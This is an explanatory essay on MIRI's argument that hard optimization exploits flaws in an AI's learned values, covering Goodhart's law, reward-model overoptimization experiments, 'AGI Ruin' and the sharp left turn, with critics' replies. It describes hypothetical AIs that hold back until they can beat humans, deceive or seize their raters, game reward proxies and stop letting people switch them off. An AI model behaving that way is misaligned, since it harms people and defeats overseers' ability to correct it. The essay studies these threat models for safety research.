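# MIRI's argument that strong optimization will exploit the flaws in an AI's learned values

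## The argument and the ideas it rests on

A long-running argument in AI safety holds that giving an AI almost the right values may not protect people at all, because a powerful AI will look for the outcome it rates highest, and the outcomes it rates highest will tend to be ones it badly overrates. The argument comes mainly from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that studies how to keep smarter-than-human AI from harming people. Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded MIRI, Nate Soares is its president, and Scott Garrabrant, a mathematician, worked there on the theory of optimization.

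### The smile example

In 2001 the computer scientist Bill Hibbard published a proposal for giving machines a love of humanity. Engineers would first build simple systems that learn to recognize happiness in human faces, voices and body language. They would then hard-wire what those systems had learned into more intelligent machines, so that human happiness would reward the machines and human unhappiness would punish them.

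Yudkowsky objected that a powerful enough machine of this kind would have no use for people. He predicted "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins" in a mailing-list message that Hibbard (2003) quoted and answered. Three years later, Yudkowsky asked in a draft chapter whether the galaxy would end up covered in molecule-sized pictures of smiley faces. In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) singled out that line for substituting drama for reasoning.

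Suppose an AI is maximizing the number of smiling faces and has a fixed stock of matter, M. If each face uses an amount m, the AI can make M/m faces, so it can make more by shrinking m, down to the smallest arrangement of atoms that it still classifies as a smile. The atoms in one human head would make something like 10²³ faces of a few thousand atoms each, far more than the smiles of eight billion contented people.

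A weak AI with this goal would look well behaved because it cannot build molecules to order and can only get smiles by pleasing the people around it. Yudkowsky wrote in *Magical Categories* that such an AI "would appear to work correctly during its childhood". Its good behavior could stop once it was able to do more, without any deceit or change in its goal. The 2003 message also mentioned that an AI that already had the mannequins in mind might deliberately hold back for as long as it expected to lose a fight with humans. Someone who saw only the AI's behavior could not tell either case from an AI that cares about happiness.

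Hibbard thought the scenario contradicted itself because it requires an AI that is clever enough to take over the galaxy but too stupid to tell a tiny smiley face from a human one. His 2003 message contains a better objection. He wrote that a baby loves its mother because of warmth, milk and touch, and that as the child's mind develops, those simple values become tied to a rich understanding of who the mother is. He argued that an intelligent machine would likewise come to connect happiness with family life, freedom and meaningful work, and would not replace people with mannequins, just as he would not replace his wife with a doll and a tape recording.

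Yudkowsky answers by distinguishing between telling two things apart and deciding whether both belong in the same category. Suppose trainers label three smiles as positive and some frowns, cats, boats and cars as negative, and the AI later meets a molecular smiley face. Some rules that fit every training example count it as a smile, and others don't. The number of possible rules is enormous, because there are 2^65,536 black-and-white images 256 pixels on a side, and each way of sorting them into smiles and non-smiles is a different rule. The AI could therefore recognize that the molecular face is unlike a human one and still value it.

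This refutes the charge of contradiction, but it does not show that training would produce the bad rule, since the data fit the good one just as well. Which rule an AI learns depends on what its learning method favors, and the baby in Hibbard's example learned the right one.

### True values, proxies and extremes

A *utility function* assigns each possible outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. In the smile example, the AI's utility function counts smiles, but Hibbard wanted human happiness, along with many things he had no reason to mention, such as people continuing to exist.

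The letters V and U below follow MIRI's *New paper* (2018), an announcement of work that Garrabrant co-wrote. V stands for *true values*, meaning what people want, as they would judge it with full information. U stands for the *proxy*, the measure or goal that something optimizes in place of V. A proxy can be a target a manager sets, a score a programmer writes, or the values an AI has picked up in training. People choose U because it correlates with V in the cases they have seen, as smiles correlate with happiness.

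*Optimization pressure* is how strongly a process selects for high U. One simple way to increase it is to compare more options before choosing the best. *Optimization Amplifies* (Garrabrant, 2018) illustrates this with random numbers from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A number picked blindly has only a few chances in 100,000 of exceeding 4, but the largest number in a long enough list will almost certainly exceed 4, even though every number comes from the same bell curve.

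*Goodhart's law*, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, describes a problem familiar outside AI. A measure that tracked a goal tends to stop tracking it once people select for the measure. *Goodhart's Curse*, an article on Arbital, a website where Yudkowsky set out much of his thinking on AI, gives the example of IBM paying programmers by the line of code. Line count is a weak measure of a programmer's useful work, and it becomes weaker once it determines pay. Yudkowsky uses "Goodhart's curse" for the version in which the search for high U itself favors places where U exceeds V.

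The smiley faces illustrate a more specific claim, which Yudkowsky named in *Edge instantiation*. The claim is that the option scoring highest on a stated goal is usually a strange extreme that whoever set the goal never had in mind. If "smile" were merely ambiguous, an AI might choose at random among the things the word could cover, and it would usually choose something fairly normal. A maximizer instead chooses the highest-scoring option, which is usually an odd one.

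Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of the standard AI textbook, explained why in *Of myths and moonshine* (2014). When a system optimizes a function of n variables but its objective depends on only k of them, he wrote, it will "often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". The objective includes the number of smiles but not their size, so the system makes each smile as small as possible. By the same logic, an AI that maximized human safety would reduce human freedom to zero.

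The qualifier "often" is needed because an AI would have no reason to move a variable that had no connection with its objective. The effect appears when the neglected variable competes with the objective for something. For example, making faces larger uses matter that could go into making more of them. *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* adds that Russell's observation is likely to hold when a system pushes some variable to an unusual maximum or minimum, but is less obvious when the system only needs to bring its variables to ordinary, plausible values.

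Yudkowsky argues that forbidding a bad extreme does not help much, because the best remaining option is then the next extreme. In his example, an AI is told to fill a cauldron, and its utility function rises with the amount of water touching the inside. It floods the workshop. The programmer adds a rule that it may not move more than 50 kilograms of material, so it builds helpers without breaking that limit, and the helpers flood the workshop.

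The argument rests on two assumptions, both of which Yudkowsky states. One is that intelligence does not by itself make an agent care about what its instructions were meant to achieve, which he calls the orthogonality thesis. The other is that human values are complicated. If they were simple enough to write out in full, U could equal V, and the outcome that scored highest on U would also be the best one.

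### The argument in three premises

The smile-maximizer is a cartoon, since its goal leaves out nearly everything people care about. MIRI's argument is about an AI that has learned a far better approximation, and it needs these steps:

1. Hard selection on U finds options where U far exceeds V.
2. Training leaves such gaps between U and V in an AI's values, and the gaps stay hidden until the AI is powerful.
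3. A capable AI selects hard on its own values.

MIRI concludes that a powerful AI trained to share human values will pick the options where its version of those values is most wrong.

The pieces of this argument come from about a decade of writing, and no single MIRI text puts them together in this form. Yudkowsky's Arbital pages date from the mid-2010s; he last edited the one on edge instantiation in March 2016. Garrabrant published a classification of four ways in which proxies fail in December 2017 and a post on amplification in 2018. Yudkowsky's "AGI Ruin", published in 2022, lists reasons to expect disaster, and MIRI has since republished it in an edited version. Soares's essay from the same year describes what he calls the sharp left turn, a predicted moment when an AI's abilities outrun its alignment. Yudkowsky and Soares wrote a book together in 2025.

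Unlike the other texts, Garrabrant's two posts are general analyses of what selection does to a measure, and they apply to hiring basketball players by height as much as to AI. Others build on the posts for the first premise, but the posts include no argument that training will give an AI flawed values or that an AI will push those values to their limit. Someone can therefore accept all of Garrabrant's mathematics and still reject the conclusion.

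The first premise also has a gap, because an option can fall far short of its score and still be very good. The winner of a talent contest, for example, is usually a little worse than the judges thought but still a fine singer. The conclusion is alarming only if the options that a powerful AI selects are bad by V, not just overrated.

### Could the AI treat its values as a guess?

Most newcomers first think of building the AI to treat U as an uncertain estimate of what people want and to keep learning.

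Russell has turned this idea into a research program. In *If We Succeed* (2022), he argues that AI researchers should stop giving machines fixed objectives. A machine's only aim would instead be to satisfy human preferences, which it would start out unsure of and learn about from human behavior. He models this as an "assistance game" between a human who knows the payoffs and a robot that must maximize them without knowing them. The robot starts with a *prior*, a spread of probabilities over what the human might want, and updates it as the two interact. Such a robot has good reason to let people switch it off, since their wish to do so is evidence that it is making a mistake. Unlike the smile-maximizer, it also tends to leave alone the parts of the world whose value it does not know.

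Yudkowsky agrees that this is the obvious thing to want, but he argues in the Arbital article that it moves the error to another place, and he introduces a third quantity to show where. V is still what people actually want. T, the formal target, is whatever the designers' definition of "what people want" picks out when the AI applies it literally. U is now the AI's current estimate of T. As the AI learns more, U moves toward T, and the errors in that estimate disappear. Learning does not reduce any difference between T and V, because V appears nowhere in the AI's instructions.

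In his example, the designers define human values in terms of human brains. While the AI is young, it knows little about brains, so it is very unsure of T and treats what people do and say as evidence. If they tell it that killing the housecat is bad, it listens. Later, the AI becomes able to scan a brain in complete detail and works out what T is. Under the designers' definition, the optimum is to feed people heroin, "because that is what human brains maximally want". People shout at the AI to stop. Earlier, it would have treated their protests as evidence about T, but now it knows T directly and has nothing left to learn from them.

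To use invented numbers, suppose the young AI thinks T is equally likely to score universal heroin at +100 or −1,000. The expected score is −450, so the AI rejects it. After the scan, the AI is certain the score is +100, and it chooses universal heroin if no other option scores as high. The true value by V might have been −1,000 throughout. The AI's ignorance had kept people safe, and it lost that ignorance by learning, as its designers hoped it would.

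Making the uncertainty permanent would not help, because if no evidence can ever bear on T, shouts of "stop" are not evidence either. Russell likewise argues that uncertainty that nothing can resolve averages out into a single fixed objective, and that his proposal works only because the machine keeps getting information from people. A designer could instead have the AI avoid anything that might be terrible under some reading of human values. Yudkowsky expects an AI that cautious to do nothing until its frustrated programmers add exceptions for cases that look safe, and those exceptions will have flaws of their own.

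Uncertainty also doesn't help if it covers the wrong possibilities. In *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference*, Scott Alexander (2022) sums up the dispute between MIRI and Russell's center with a joke about an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favorite color, and is unsure only which color that is. Russell's own results carry a condition that excludes this AI. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, he says that the robot provably does people no harm on balance "under certain assumptions about the support and bias" of its prior. The "support" is the set of possibilities to which the prior gives any chance. If V is not in that set, the AI will never learn it, however long it watches humans.

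Yudkowsky's reply depends on how the designers define T. It assumes that they fix the definition in advance, that a capable AI can find out everything the definition refers to, and that the result differs from V somewhere important. "What brains maximally want" easily meets all three conditions. A more careful designer could define T as what people would endorse if they were fully informed, which is nearly the definition of V. A brain scan that revealed a craving for heroin would then not settle what T is.

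By Yudkowsky's reasoning, that designer would still have to turn the phrase into something a machine can use, including a rule for inferring from people's behavior what they would endorse. Russell shows how such a rule can go wrong. If a chess player blunders and loses, a machine that assumes people always act rationally will conclude that the player wanted to lose. Russell treats this as a research problem, to be solved by giving machines a realistic model of human thinking. Yudkowsky expects some such error to remain and a powerful AI to find it. The heroin example doesn't show which of them is right, because Yudkowsky chose a definition with an obvious flaw.

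## How selecting hard for an imperfect measure magnifies its errors

Yudkowsky expects a powerful AI to find whatever error its designers leave in its values. This is the first premise of MIRI's argument, and because it is a claim about selection in general, it should also hold for a hiring committee. Much of it follows from arithmetic. Whether selecting hard on an imperfect measure U produces a bad option, and not just an overrated one, depends on how the errors in U are spread over the options.

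### Four ways for a measure to fail

Garrabrant's *Goodhart Taxonomy* (2017) separates four mechanisms, mostly with examples from basketball.

- *Regressional*: selecting for U also selects for the error in U. Height helps a player, but a random seven-footer would probably lose to the best player in the game, who was 6'3" when Garrabrant wrote.
- *Causal*: U and V go together, but U does not produce V, so pushing U up leaves V where it was. Someone who notices that good players are tall and takes up basketball in order to grow is making this mistake.
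- *Extremal*: very high U occurs only in unusual situations, in which U no longer tracks V. Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8'11", needed leg braces to walk.
- *Adversarial*: someone with other goals learns what U is and games it, as players do when they lie about their height.

Garrabrant's adversarial category includes an AI that behaves well only until it can take over. The first premise does not depend on such scheming, and the argument for it rests mainly on regressional and extremal errors.

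### Ordinary noise

Suppose that U is V plus a random error, that V and the error both follow bell curves centered on zero, and that the error has nothing to do with V. Write σ_V and σ_E for the two standard deviations. Among options with a score of u, the average true value is

E[V | U = u] = u × σ_V² / (σ_V² + σ_E²)

If the two standard deviations are equal, the fraction is one half. An option that scores 4 is then worth 2 on average, and one that scores 8 is worth 4, so the overestimate and the value both double. Because the fraction is always positive, the option with the highest U is the best bet however hard one selects. Garrabrant calls this effect "by far the most benign" of the four, and also the hardest to avoid.

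Yudkowsky's Arbital article gives an example in which errors that also average zero lead to a much worse result. It illustrates the *optimizer's curse*, in which an agent that picks the action with the highest estimated value tends to pick one it has overestimated, even if its estimates are right on average. The agent chooses among ten actions. Five are worth $10 each, and its estimates of them have a standard deviation of $2. The other five are worth −$20 each, and its estimates of them have a standard deviation of $100.

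Yudkowsky says the agent will probably choose badly but doesn't give the odds, which work out to about 90%. The best-looking good action will have an estimate of about $12. Each bad action has a 63% chance of falling short of that, so all five fall short only about 10% of the time (0.63⁵). The rest of the time, the agent picks a bad action. It loses about $17 on average, while picking at random would lose $5. With just one action of each kind, the agent would pick the bad one only 38% of the time and lose about $1.50 on average, which is better than picking at random. Adding more options of the same two kinds is therefore enough to make choosing by estimate worse than choosing at random.

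This is consistent with the formula, which assumed that good and bad options have equally noisy scores. In Yudkowsky's example, the worst actions are also the ones the agent is least sure about. An agent that knew this could correct for it. The researchers who first described the curse proposed starting from a prior about what such actions are usually worth and pulling each estimate toward it, more strongly the noisier the estimate is. If the agent knows that actions like these are worth about −$5, give or take $15, it would cut a $96 estimate, which is typical for the best-looking bad action, to about −$3. It would barely change the $12 estimate.

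Yudkowsky answers that the prior and the noise levels can also be wrong, and that a wide search will find the options where they are most wrong. This is a fair worry when the search is very wide. In his own example, though, the correction usually works even with a large error. An agent that estimated the noise at $40 when it was really $100 would still choose a good action about 70% of the time.

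### Options nobody has seen before

In the bell-curve example from *Optimization Amplifies*, only about 0.003% of the numbers exceed 4 (Garrabrant's figure of 0.006% also counts those below −4). But in a sample of a million, the largest is typically close to 4.9, and the chance that none exceeds 4 is about 2 in 100 trillion. So the people who checked U against V may never have seen the kind of option that hard selection will return.

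*Goodhart Taxonomy* gives a small model in which selecting hard ruins the result. Each option is a point on a plane with coordinates U and V. The two are correlated and follow bell curves, but only points inside a circle are possible. With a correlation of 0.8, standard deviations of 1 and a circle of radius 6 around zero, the most likely V for a given U is 0.8 × U, as long as that point lies inside the circle. The circle caps V at √(36 − U²).

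| U | 0.8 × U | Highest possible V | Most likely V |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6 | 5.7 | 1.6 |
| 4 | 3.2 | 4.5 | 3.2 |
| 4.7 | 3.8 | 3.7 | 3.7 |
| 5 | 4.0 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 5.5 | 4.4 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| 6 | 4.8 | 0 | 0 |

Up to a score of about 4.7, a higher U means a better option. Past that point, the correlation no longer matters and the selected option's value depends only on the edge of the circle. At U = 6, the selected option is worth 0, the same as the average option.

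It would take roughly a million random draws to reach the turning point and something like 10¹⁹ to push U above 5.9, where V can be at most 1.1. Few random searches will get that far, but a system that can construct a high-scoring option directly is not protected by this limit.

Garrabrant's other example in *Optimization Amplifies* is about a tiny mistake in the target. Suppose you draw numbers uniformly between 0 and 1 and keep the one farthest from 0.499. With ten draws, the winner is above the target 51% of the time. If the target is 0.501 instead, the winner is above it 49% of the time, so the mistake hardly matters. With a million draws, the winner is practically certain to be close to 1 if the target is 0.499 and close to 0 if it is 0.501.

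This example supports MIRI less than it seems to, because very little is lost when the answer flips. Let the true value V be a number's distance from 0.501, and the proxy U its distance from 0.499. Maximizing U gives a number near 1 instead of near 0, but that number's V is 0.499, and the best possible V is 0.501. In general, if U is never off by more than some amount e, the option with the highest U is at most 2e worse than the best option, because U can overrate the former by at most e and underrate the latter by at most e. No amount of selection can therefore cause a large loss if the proxy is only slightly wrong everywhere. U has to be badly wrong about some option, as it is about the molecular smiley faces, for the loss to be large.

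### When does selection do harm?

Yudkowsky acknowledges in the Arbital article that nobody has written out the exact conditions for Goodhart's curse "in a convincing way". Thomas Kwa and Drake Thomas took up the question in *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* (2023), keeping the assumption that the error is independent of V but letting both have distributions other than the bell curve. On a bell curve, extreme values become rare very quickly. Fewer than 1% of the values above 4 standard deviations are also above 5. In a *heavy-tailed* distribution, extreme values become rare slowly. For instance, if the chance of an error larger than x falls as 1/x³, an error above 100 has a 97% chance of also being above 101. A huge score can come from a huge V or a huge error, and it will mostly come from whichever has the heavier tail.

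Kwa and Thomas proved that if the error's tail is sufficiently heavier than V's, very hard selection leaves average V where it would have been with no selection. In their worked example, average V rises at first and then falls back as selection gets harder. If the error's tail is light enough and V has no upper limit, average V instead grows without bound. They call the heavy-tailed case "catastrophic Goodhart", by analogy with "catastrophic forgetting", in which a neural network completely loses an old skill when it learns a new one. The name slightly overstates the problem, since with an independent error the selected options are never worse on average than random ones.

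The weak assumption is that the error in a plan's rating is independent of the plan's true value, and Kwa and Thomas say that this fails in real life. For example, a more elaborate plan is likely to have larger effects and be harder to judge. One reviewer of their post objected that when a proposal contains superhumanly clever manipulation, the error in people's ratings of it will not behave like random noise.

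If the errors are not independent of V, harder selection can lower average V without limit. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) constructs a case where this happens even though the errors average zero and have the same variance at every level of V, because the errors of the worst options have the heaviest tails. The paper also simulates a recommender system whose content gradually changes what its user likes. The measure used to choose between versions of the system underestimated that influence but still had a correlation of 0.8 with the true goal. Of 100,000 candidate versions, the one that scored highest on the measure scored 986 on the true goal, while the best scored 56,539.

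Tradeoffs are a more familiar source of harm. *Against Proxy Optimization*, by the philosopher Sven Neth, examines a 2020 model by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell in which resources are limited, V depends on several goods, and U counts only some of them. Maximizing U drives all the goods it ignores down to their minimum, much as Russell had warned. In Neth's example, whether this makes things worse depends on where people start. V is happiness plus beauty, neither can go below 0, and the amounts x and y must satisfy 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. The best possible world has about 3.32 of each. Maximizing a U that counts only happiness leads to a world with 4.25 of happiness and no beauty. If people started with 3 of each, V falls from 6 to 4.25, but if they started with 2 of each, it rises from 4 to 4.25.

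Neth proposes two conditions. "Minimal Balance" holds if every best possible world keeps at least one of the ignored goods above its minimum, and it guarantees that maximizing U misses the best outcome. "Actual Balance", which is stronger, holds if some ignored good is above its minimum today and every possible world with that good at its minimum is worse than today's. Under this condition, maximizing U eventually leaves people worse off than if they had done nothing. Most people would accept that the condition holds if U ignored human survival.

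Both results are about goods that U leaves out. Neth notes that a proxy can instead include every good but give some the wrong weights. If U in his example gave beauty 90% of its proper weight, maximizing U would produce a V of 6.640, only slightly below the best possible 6.644. MIRI's conclusion therefore depends heavily on which kind of mistake an AI's learned values contain.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove a stronger theorem in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. They give conditions under which a sufficiently capable agent causes catastrophe with virtually any fixed objective that scores outcomes, unless its designer supplies an impractically large amount of information about V. Under the same conditions, random behavior is safe, and an agent with suitably limited abilities does real good. The result depends heavily on the setting they have in mind, a world where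 nearly all outcomes are close to worthless, so that competently pursuing an arbitrary goal is far worse than acting at random. Readers who doubt that the real world is like this have no reason to accept the conclusion.

*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that harm is the plausible default because the harmless cases require narrow conditions. It also argues that nobody can tell in advance at what point further optimization becomes harmful, and concludes that developers need a principled limit on optimization. But a condition that looks narrow in a theorem can be common in practice, so it helps to look at systems that people have built.

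### Experiments on reward models

A *reward model* is a network that developers train on human judgments to score an AI's outputs. They then use those scores to train the AI. The reward model is a proxy in the sense of the first premise, and researchers can vary how hard they select for its score.

The classic measurements come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), a study from OpenAI. To avoid the cost of collecting thousands of human judgments, the researchers replaced the people with a reward model of 6 billion parameters and defined its "gold" score as V. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its comparisons of pairs of answers, and used the smaller models' scores as U. They then selected for U in two ways. In *best-of-n*, a language model writes n answers and the one with the highest U is kept.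 In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model itself so that its answers score higher.

With both methods the gold score rose, peaked and then fell. To describe the curves, Gao and colleagues used the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far a model's outputs have moved from those of the original model. For best-of-n it equals ln n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 when n is 1,000. If d is the square root of the divergence, the gold score follows

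best-of-n: V = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: V = d(α − β ln d)

α reflects how fast V improves at first, and β reflects how fast that improvement wears off. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β), and the whole gain is gone at twice that distance. The researchers chose this formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

Normally distributed noise would have kept the gold score rising, so Gao and colleagues mainly blame extremal errors for the fall. Larger reward models had a smaller β and held up better under optimization. Replacing a language model of 1.2 billion parameters with one of 6 billion barely changed the divergence at which the gold score peaked or the gap between U and V. This fits poorly with the idea that more capable systems exploit a proxy more, but the team tried only those two sizes, and neither model was capable of manipulating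 its score on purpose.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, found little sign of the heavy tails that might have explained the fall. They also proved that heavy-tailed error can make a common safeguard fail, namely a penalty on KL divergence that keeps a model close to its original behavior. A model could very rarely give a vastly overrated answer, which would raise its average U as high as one likes while adding almost no divergence and leaving V no better than before.

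They then examined two open reward models, whose scores looked light-tailed, though one set of results was ambiguous. They also searched for inputs that one of the models would greatly overrate. If a language model produced the most overrated one they found 1% of the time, its average score would rise by less than 0.03, while its divergence would be as large as if it chose the best of more than a million answers. By their theorem, a light-tailed error that was also independent of V would not have made V fall. Kwa and colleagues therefore suspect that the error is not independent of V, and that the answers a reward model overrates most tend to have features that lower V.

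The OpenAI experiments used a model in place of human judgment, but the same pattern appears when V is whether an answer is correct. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) uses several reward models to pick answers to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. As n grows, the share of correct answers rises and then falls.

To test how much extra training data helps, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the OpenAI design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and recorded the highest gold score that best-of-n reached, with n up to 8,192. This peak rose with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. For the smallest proxy, that formula accounted for 99.2% of the variation, against 57.1% for a straight line,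 but a plain logarithm did almost as well, at 99.0%. The pattern held when they added noise that flipped a third of the preference labels.

This growth is extremely slow. If the peak gain followed the formula exactly, doubling the gain would require raising the number of comparisons to the fourth power, for example from 1,000 to a trillion. Aouad and colleagues also derive a rule for stopping at a divergence that grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons relevant to a given prompt. They did not have to rely on this rule in their experiments, because they could see the peak from the gold scores.

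## Why Yudkowsky and Soares expect training to leave flaws in an AI's values

MIRI's second premise is that training leaves flaws in the AI's own values, and that these flaws stay hidden until the AI is powerful. Errors in a reward model's scores do not show that the AI wants the wrong things, because the reward model is separate from the AI it helps to train.

Yudkowsky makes his main case that training will leave flaws in an AI's values in "AGI Ruin", a numbered list that *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* (2026) still uses as a baseline for judging the field's progress. He sets a low standard for success. In the version that MIRI republished, he says he would settle for a powerful AI with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. He therefore has to show that training leaves deadly flaws, not just small ones.

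### What "AGI Ruin" claims about training

Item 16 on the list is that training an AI on a goal does not put that goal inside it. Training repeatedly adjusts the numbers in a network so that its outputs score better. The adjustments depend only on what the network does, and many inner goals could fit the same training examples, just as many rules for recognizing smiles could. Yudkowsky's evidence is natural selection, which selected our ancestors only for passing on their genes. It produced people who want food, sex and friendship, but hardly anyone who wants as many copies of their genes as possible.

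Items 18 and 19 consider what would happen if training did give an AI the goal it was scored on. In item 18, Yudkowsky points out that an AI can earn a high reward by doing what people want, but also by deceiving them or by replacing them with something that gives higher rewards. In item 19, he says more generally that developers can train an AI toward some function of its rewards and of what it senses, but know no way to point its goals at particular things in the world. For example, no test on a webcam's picture can guarantee that the world outside the picture is safe. He allows that an AI might come to care about the world by accident, as people partly do.

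Item 20 would apply even if the AI learned perfectly from human ratings. Write the average rating of an option x as

R(x) = V(x) + b(x)

where b is the error that raters make in the same direction every time. Random slips average out as ratings accumulate, but b does not. To use invented numbers, suppose an honest report is worth 6 and people rate it 6, while a slick, misleading one is worth 4 and people rate it 7. After a handful of noisy ratings, a learner might still rank the honest report higher by luck. After a million, it will be certain that people prefer the slick one, and it will be right. The best predictor of human ratings has to predict human mistakes. OpenAI's reward-model experiments could not detect this kind of error, because they used a network's scores as V.

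In item 21 of "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities", Yudkowsky argues that reality corrects an AI's false beliefs but not its wrong goals. A false belief about bridges leads to failed predictions about bridges, and training then fixes the belief. But if a wrong goal happens to fit every training case, training has no error to correct. Yudkowsky concludes that "capabilities generalize further than alignment" once they start to generalize far. Raters can correct a bad goal when it leads to behavior they recognize as bad, so the argument applies to goals that go wrong only outside training or in ways that raters misjudge.

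These claims cover an AI that wants something unrelated to its training and one that wants the reward itself. They do not rule out an AI that learns to want what its trainers intended.

### Are biased ratings deadly?

In *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, a 2023 dialogue with the alignment researcher John Wentworth, Eli Tyre accepted that human ratings contain systematic errors but did not see why these would kill anyone. He thought an AI that learned from them would just lose some value where the ratings were wrong.

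Wentworth answered that human ratings are wildly wrong in some situations, not just slightly off everywhere. One of his mild, everyday examples is that waiting in line takes up 95% of a day at a theme park but only about 30% of his memory of it. A commenter gave a more worrying example, saying that most people will say there is no limit if you ask them the most they would spend to save one child from leukemia.

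Tyre's best argument was that a trillion varied examples of happy people might pin down the concept of happiness in every respect that matters. The AI might still decide that people should live as computer emulations, which he wouldn't mind. He would be horrified if it made figures that acted as if they were having fun but weren't conscious, but he thought enough examples could rule this out.

Wentworth accepts much of this. He expects a capable AI to form a decent concept of happiness, and he thinks things might turn out all right if its planning aimed at that concept. But he argues that the AI will also form a concept of the rating process, and that aiming at high ratings will earn more reward whenever ratings and happiness diverge during training. Once powerful, such an AI might lock the raters into suits that make their fingers press the approval button.

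Tyre objected that trainers would surely simulate that situation and punish the AI for it. Wentworth answered that an AI that wanted good ratings from the real raters would leave simulated people alone, because the real raters would otherwise mark it down. Outside the simulation, the same desire would lead it to seize the raters. It would not have to deceive anyone or plan ahead during training.

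Tyre was still not convinced, because an AI might learn not to hurt people long before it could model its raters, and might then protect that value from further training. Wentworth thought simple learned urges would matter less in a more general intelligence, but granted that this depends on how the AI becomes powerful.

He also said that training on labeled examples of happiness could work even if item 20 is true. Item 20 describes what happens if the AI optimizes hard for the labels, but not whether training produces such an AI. Wentworth reads Alex Turner, a prominent critic of MIRI's argument, as more hopeful that an AI would end up aiming at happiness itself.

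### The sharp left turn

In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Soares turns item 21 into a prediction about when problems will start. He imagines a lab called OpenMind that trains AIs in video games and simulations to pursue whatever objective the operators describe in English. The AIs let designated characters remove them from a game, refrain from strip-mining in Minecraft, and answer moral questions correctly, so the lab concludes that alignment was easy.

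Then one system becomes able to master fields far outside its training, such as bioengineering and psychology. Soares calls this the sharp left turn. The system's habits of clear thinking carry over to the new fields, but its willingness to be shut down does not.

He explains the difference by calling good reasoning an attractor. Many kinds of training teach the same lessons about how to think accurately because those lessons share a simple logical structure, much as the laws of arithmetic hold whether people are adding apples or coins. The goal is a "free parameter" because the same reasoning serves any goal, so an AI can become better at reasoning without its goal moving closer to V. Better reasoning also undermines safeguards, since an AI can achieve almost any goal more easily if nobody switches it off.

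This claim is about generalization, meaning how far what an AI learned in one set of situations carries over to others, while the first premise is about extremes. The smile-maximizer's goal never changed, and it went wrong by finding stranger ways to score. But an AI whose values failed to carry over might do little damage if it did not optimize for them very strongly. The two problems make each other worse because the abilities that bring an AI into situations where nobody has compared U with V also let it search those situations for the highest U.

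Soares uses the same precedent as item 16, human evolution. Apes ate because they were hungry and could not have reasoned about genetic fitness. Humans can reason about it, but they did not switch to pursuing it, and they invented condoms.

Yudkowsky and Soares restated the case for general readers in "You Don't Get What You Train For", a chapter of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Evolution gave people a taste for sweetness because sugar contains energy, but people went on to invent sucralose, which tastes sweet and provides almost none. The book then imagines Mink, a chatbot that a company trains to delight its users, and that might end up preferring artificial conversation partners to people.

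### Is evolution a good precedent?

Quintin Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, argues that humanity's leap in capability had a cause that AI development lacks. A brain that updates itself twice a second makes about 1.2 billion updates in 20 years. For most of history, nearly all of that learning was lost when the person died, and only slow genetic change carried over to the next generation. Culture then let people pass on what they had learned. Pope estimates that even if only one part in 10,000 of each generation's learning survived, culture would have advanced about 100,000 times faster than biological evolution. AI developers already train the network itself and keep the result, so an AI could not get a comparable speedup by starting to preserve lost learning.

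Pope also denies that people strayed from a goal that evolution had trained into them, arguing that each brain starts afresh and learns from its own surroundings. Ancient and modern humans are therefore the results of two different training runs, not the same ancient brain in two settings. An AI that meets unfamiliar inputs after training is in a different situation.

Evolution's record is also better than Soares's example suggests. In the dialogue with Wentworth, Tyre said that evolution did remarkably well at making people want status. People pursue status through careers that did not exist when the desire evolved.

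In *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* (2025), Steven Byrnes agrees with Pope that evolution is a poor model of AI training, but proposes another that leaves much of Soares's worry in place. He imagines Ev, a designer who built human brains 100,000 years ago, gave them drives that worked well in Africa at the time, and left. She returns to find ice cream, birth control and video games. People still have the same drives but have invented new ways to satisfy them.

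People managed this with much the same brains they had when Ev left. They generated ideas, kept the good ones and built on them, without an outside engineer upgrading them. Byrnes expects trouble when AIs can do the same in any field, since they will keep creating situations that nobody trained them for. In early 2025 he judged that no public AI could do this to any significant degree. He thinks the hard part is doing it in fields such as philosophy and military strategy, where an AI can't use a proof checker to find out whether it is right.

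Pope and Beren Millidge, another AI researcher, argue the opposite, that alignment generalizes further than capabilities. People usually find it easier to say what they want than to work out how to get it. Someone who doesn't know how to make a super-plague can still firmly oppose making one. An AI that learned such preferences could apply them to plans no human would have thought of, and it could ask when it was unsure. Pope adds that methods for aligning AI have held up well as AI has improved. He lists eight of these methods and eleven recent advances in capability, and expects none of the methods to clash badly with any of the advances. He is more worried about AIs that keep refining their own training data, which could lead them away from human values.

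Byrnes thinks the disagreement depends largely on how closely people will supervise AI. If they take part in each discovery, they can say what they want as new options appear. If an AI makes one discovery after another by itself, its wish to be helpful has to survive repeated changes in how it understands the world. He leans toward pessimism, but calls that step "neither fine-by-default nor doomed". This seems fair, since Pope's objections remove most of the support evolution gave Soares's prediction but do not show that an AI's values would survive long stretches of unsupervised discovery.

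### Exploitable flaws in image and Go programs

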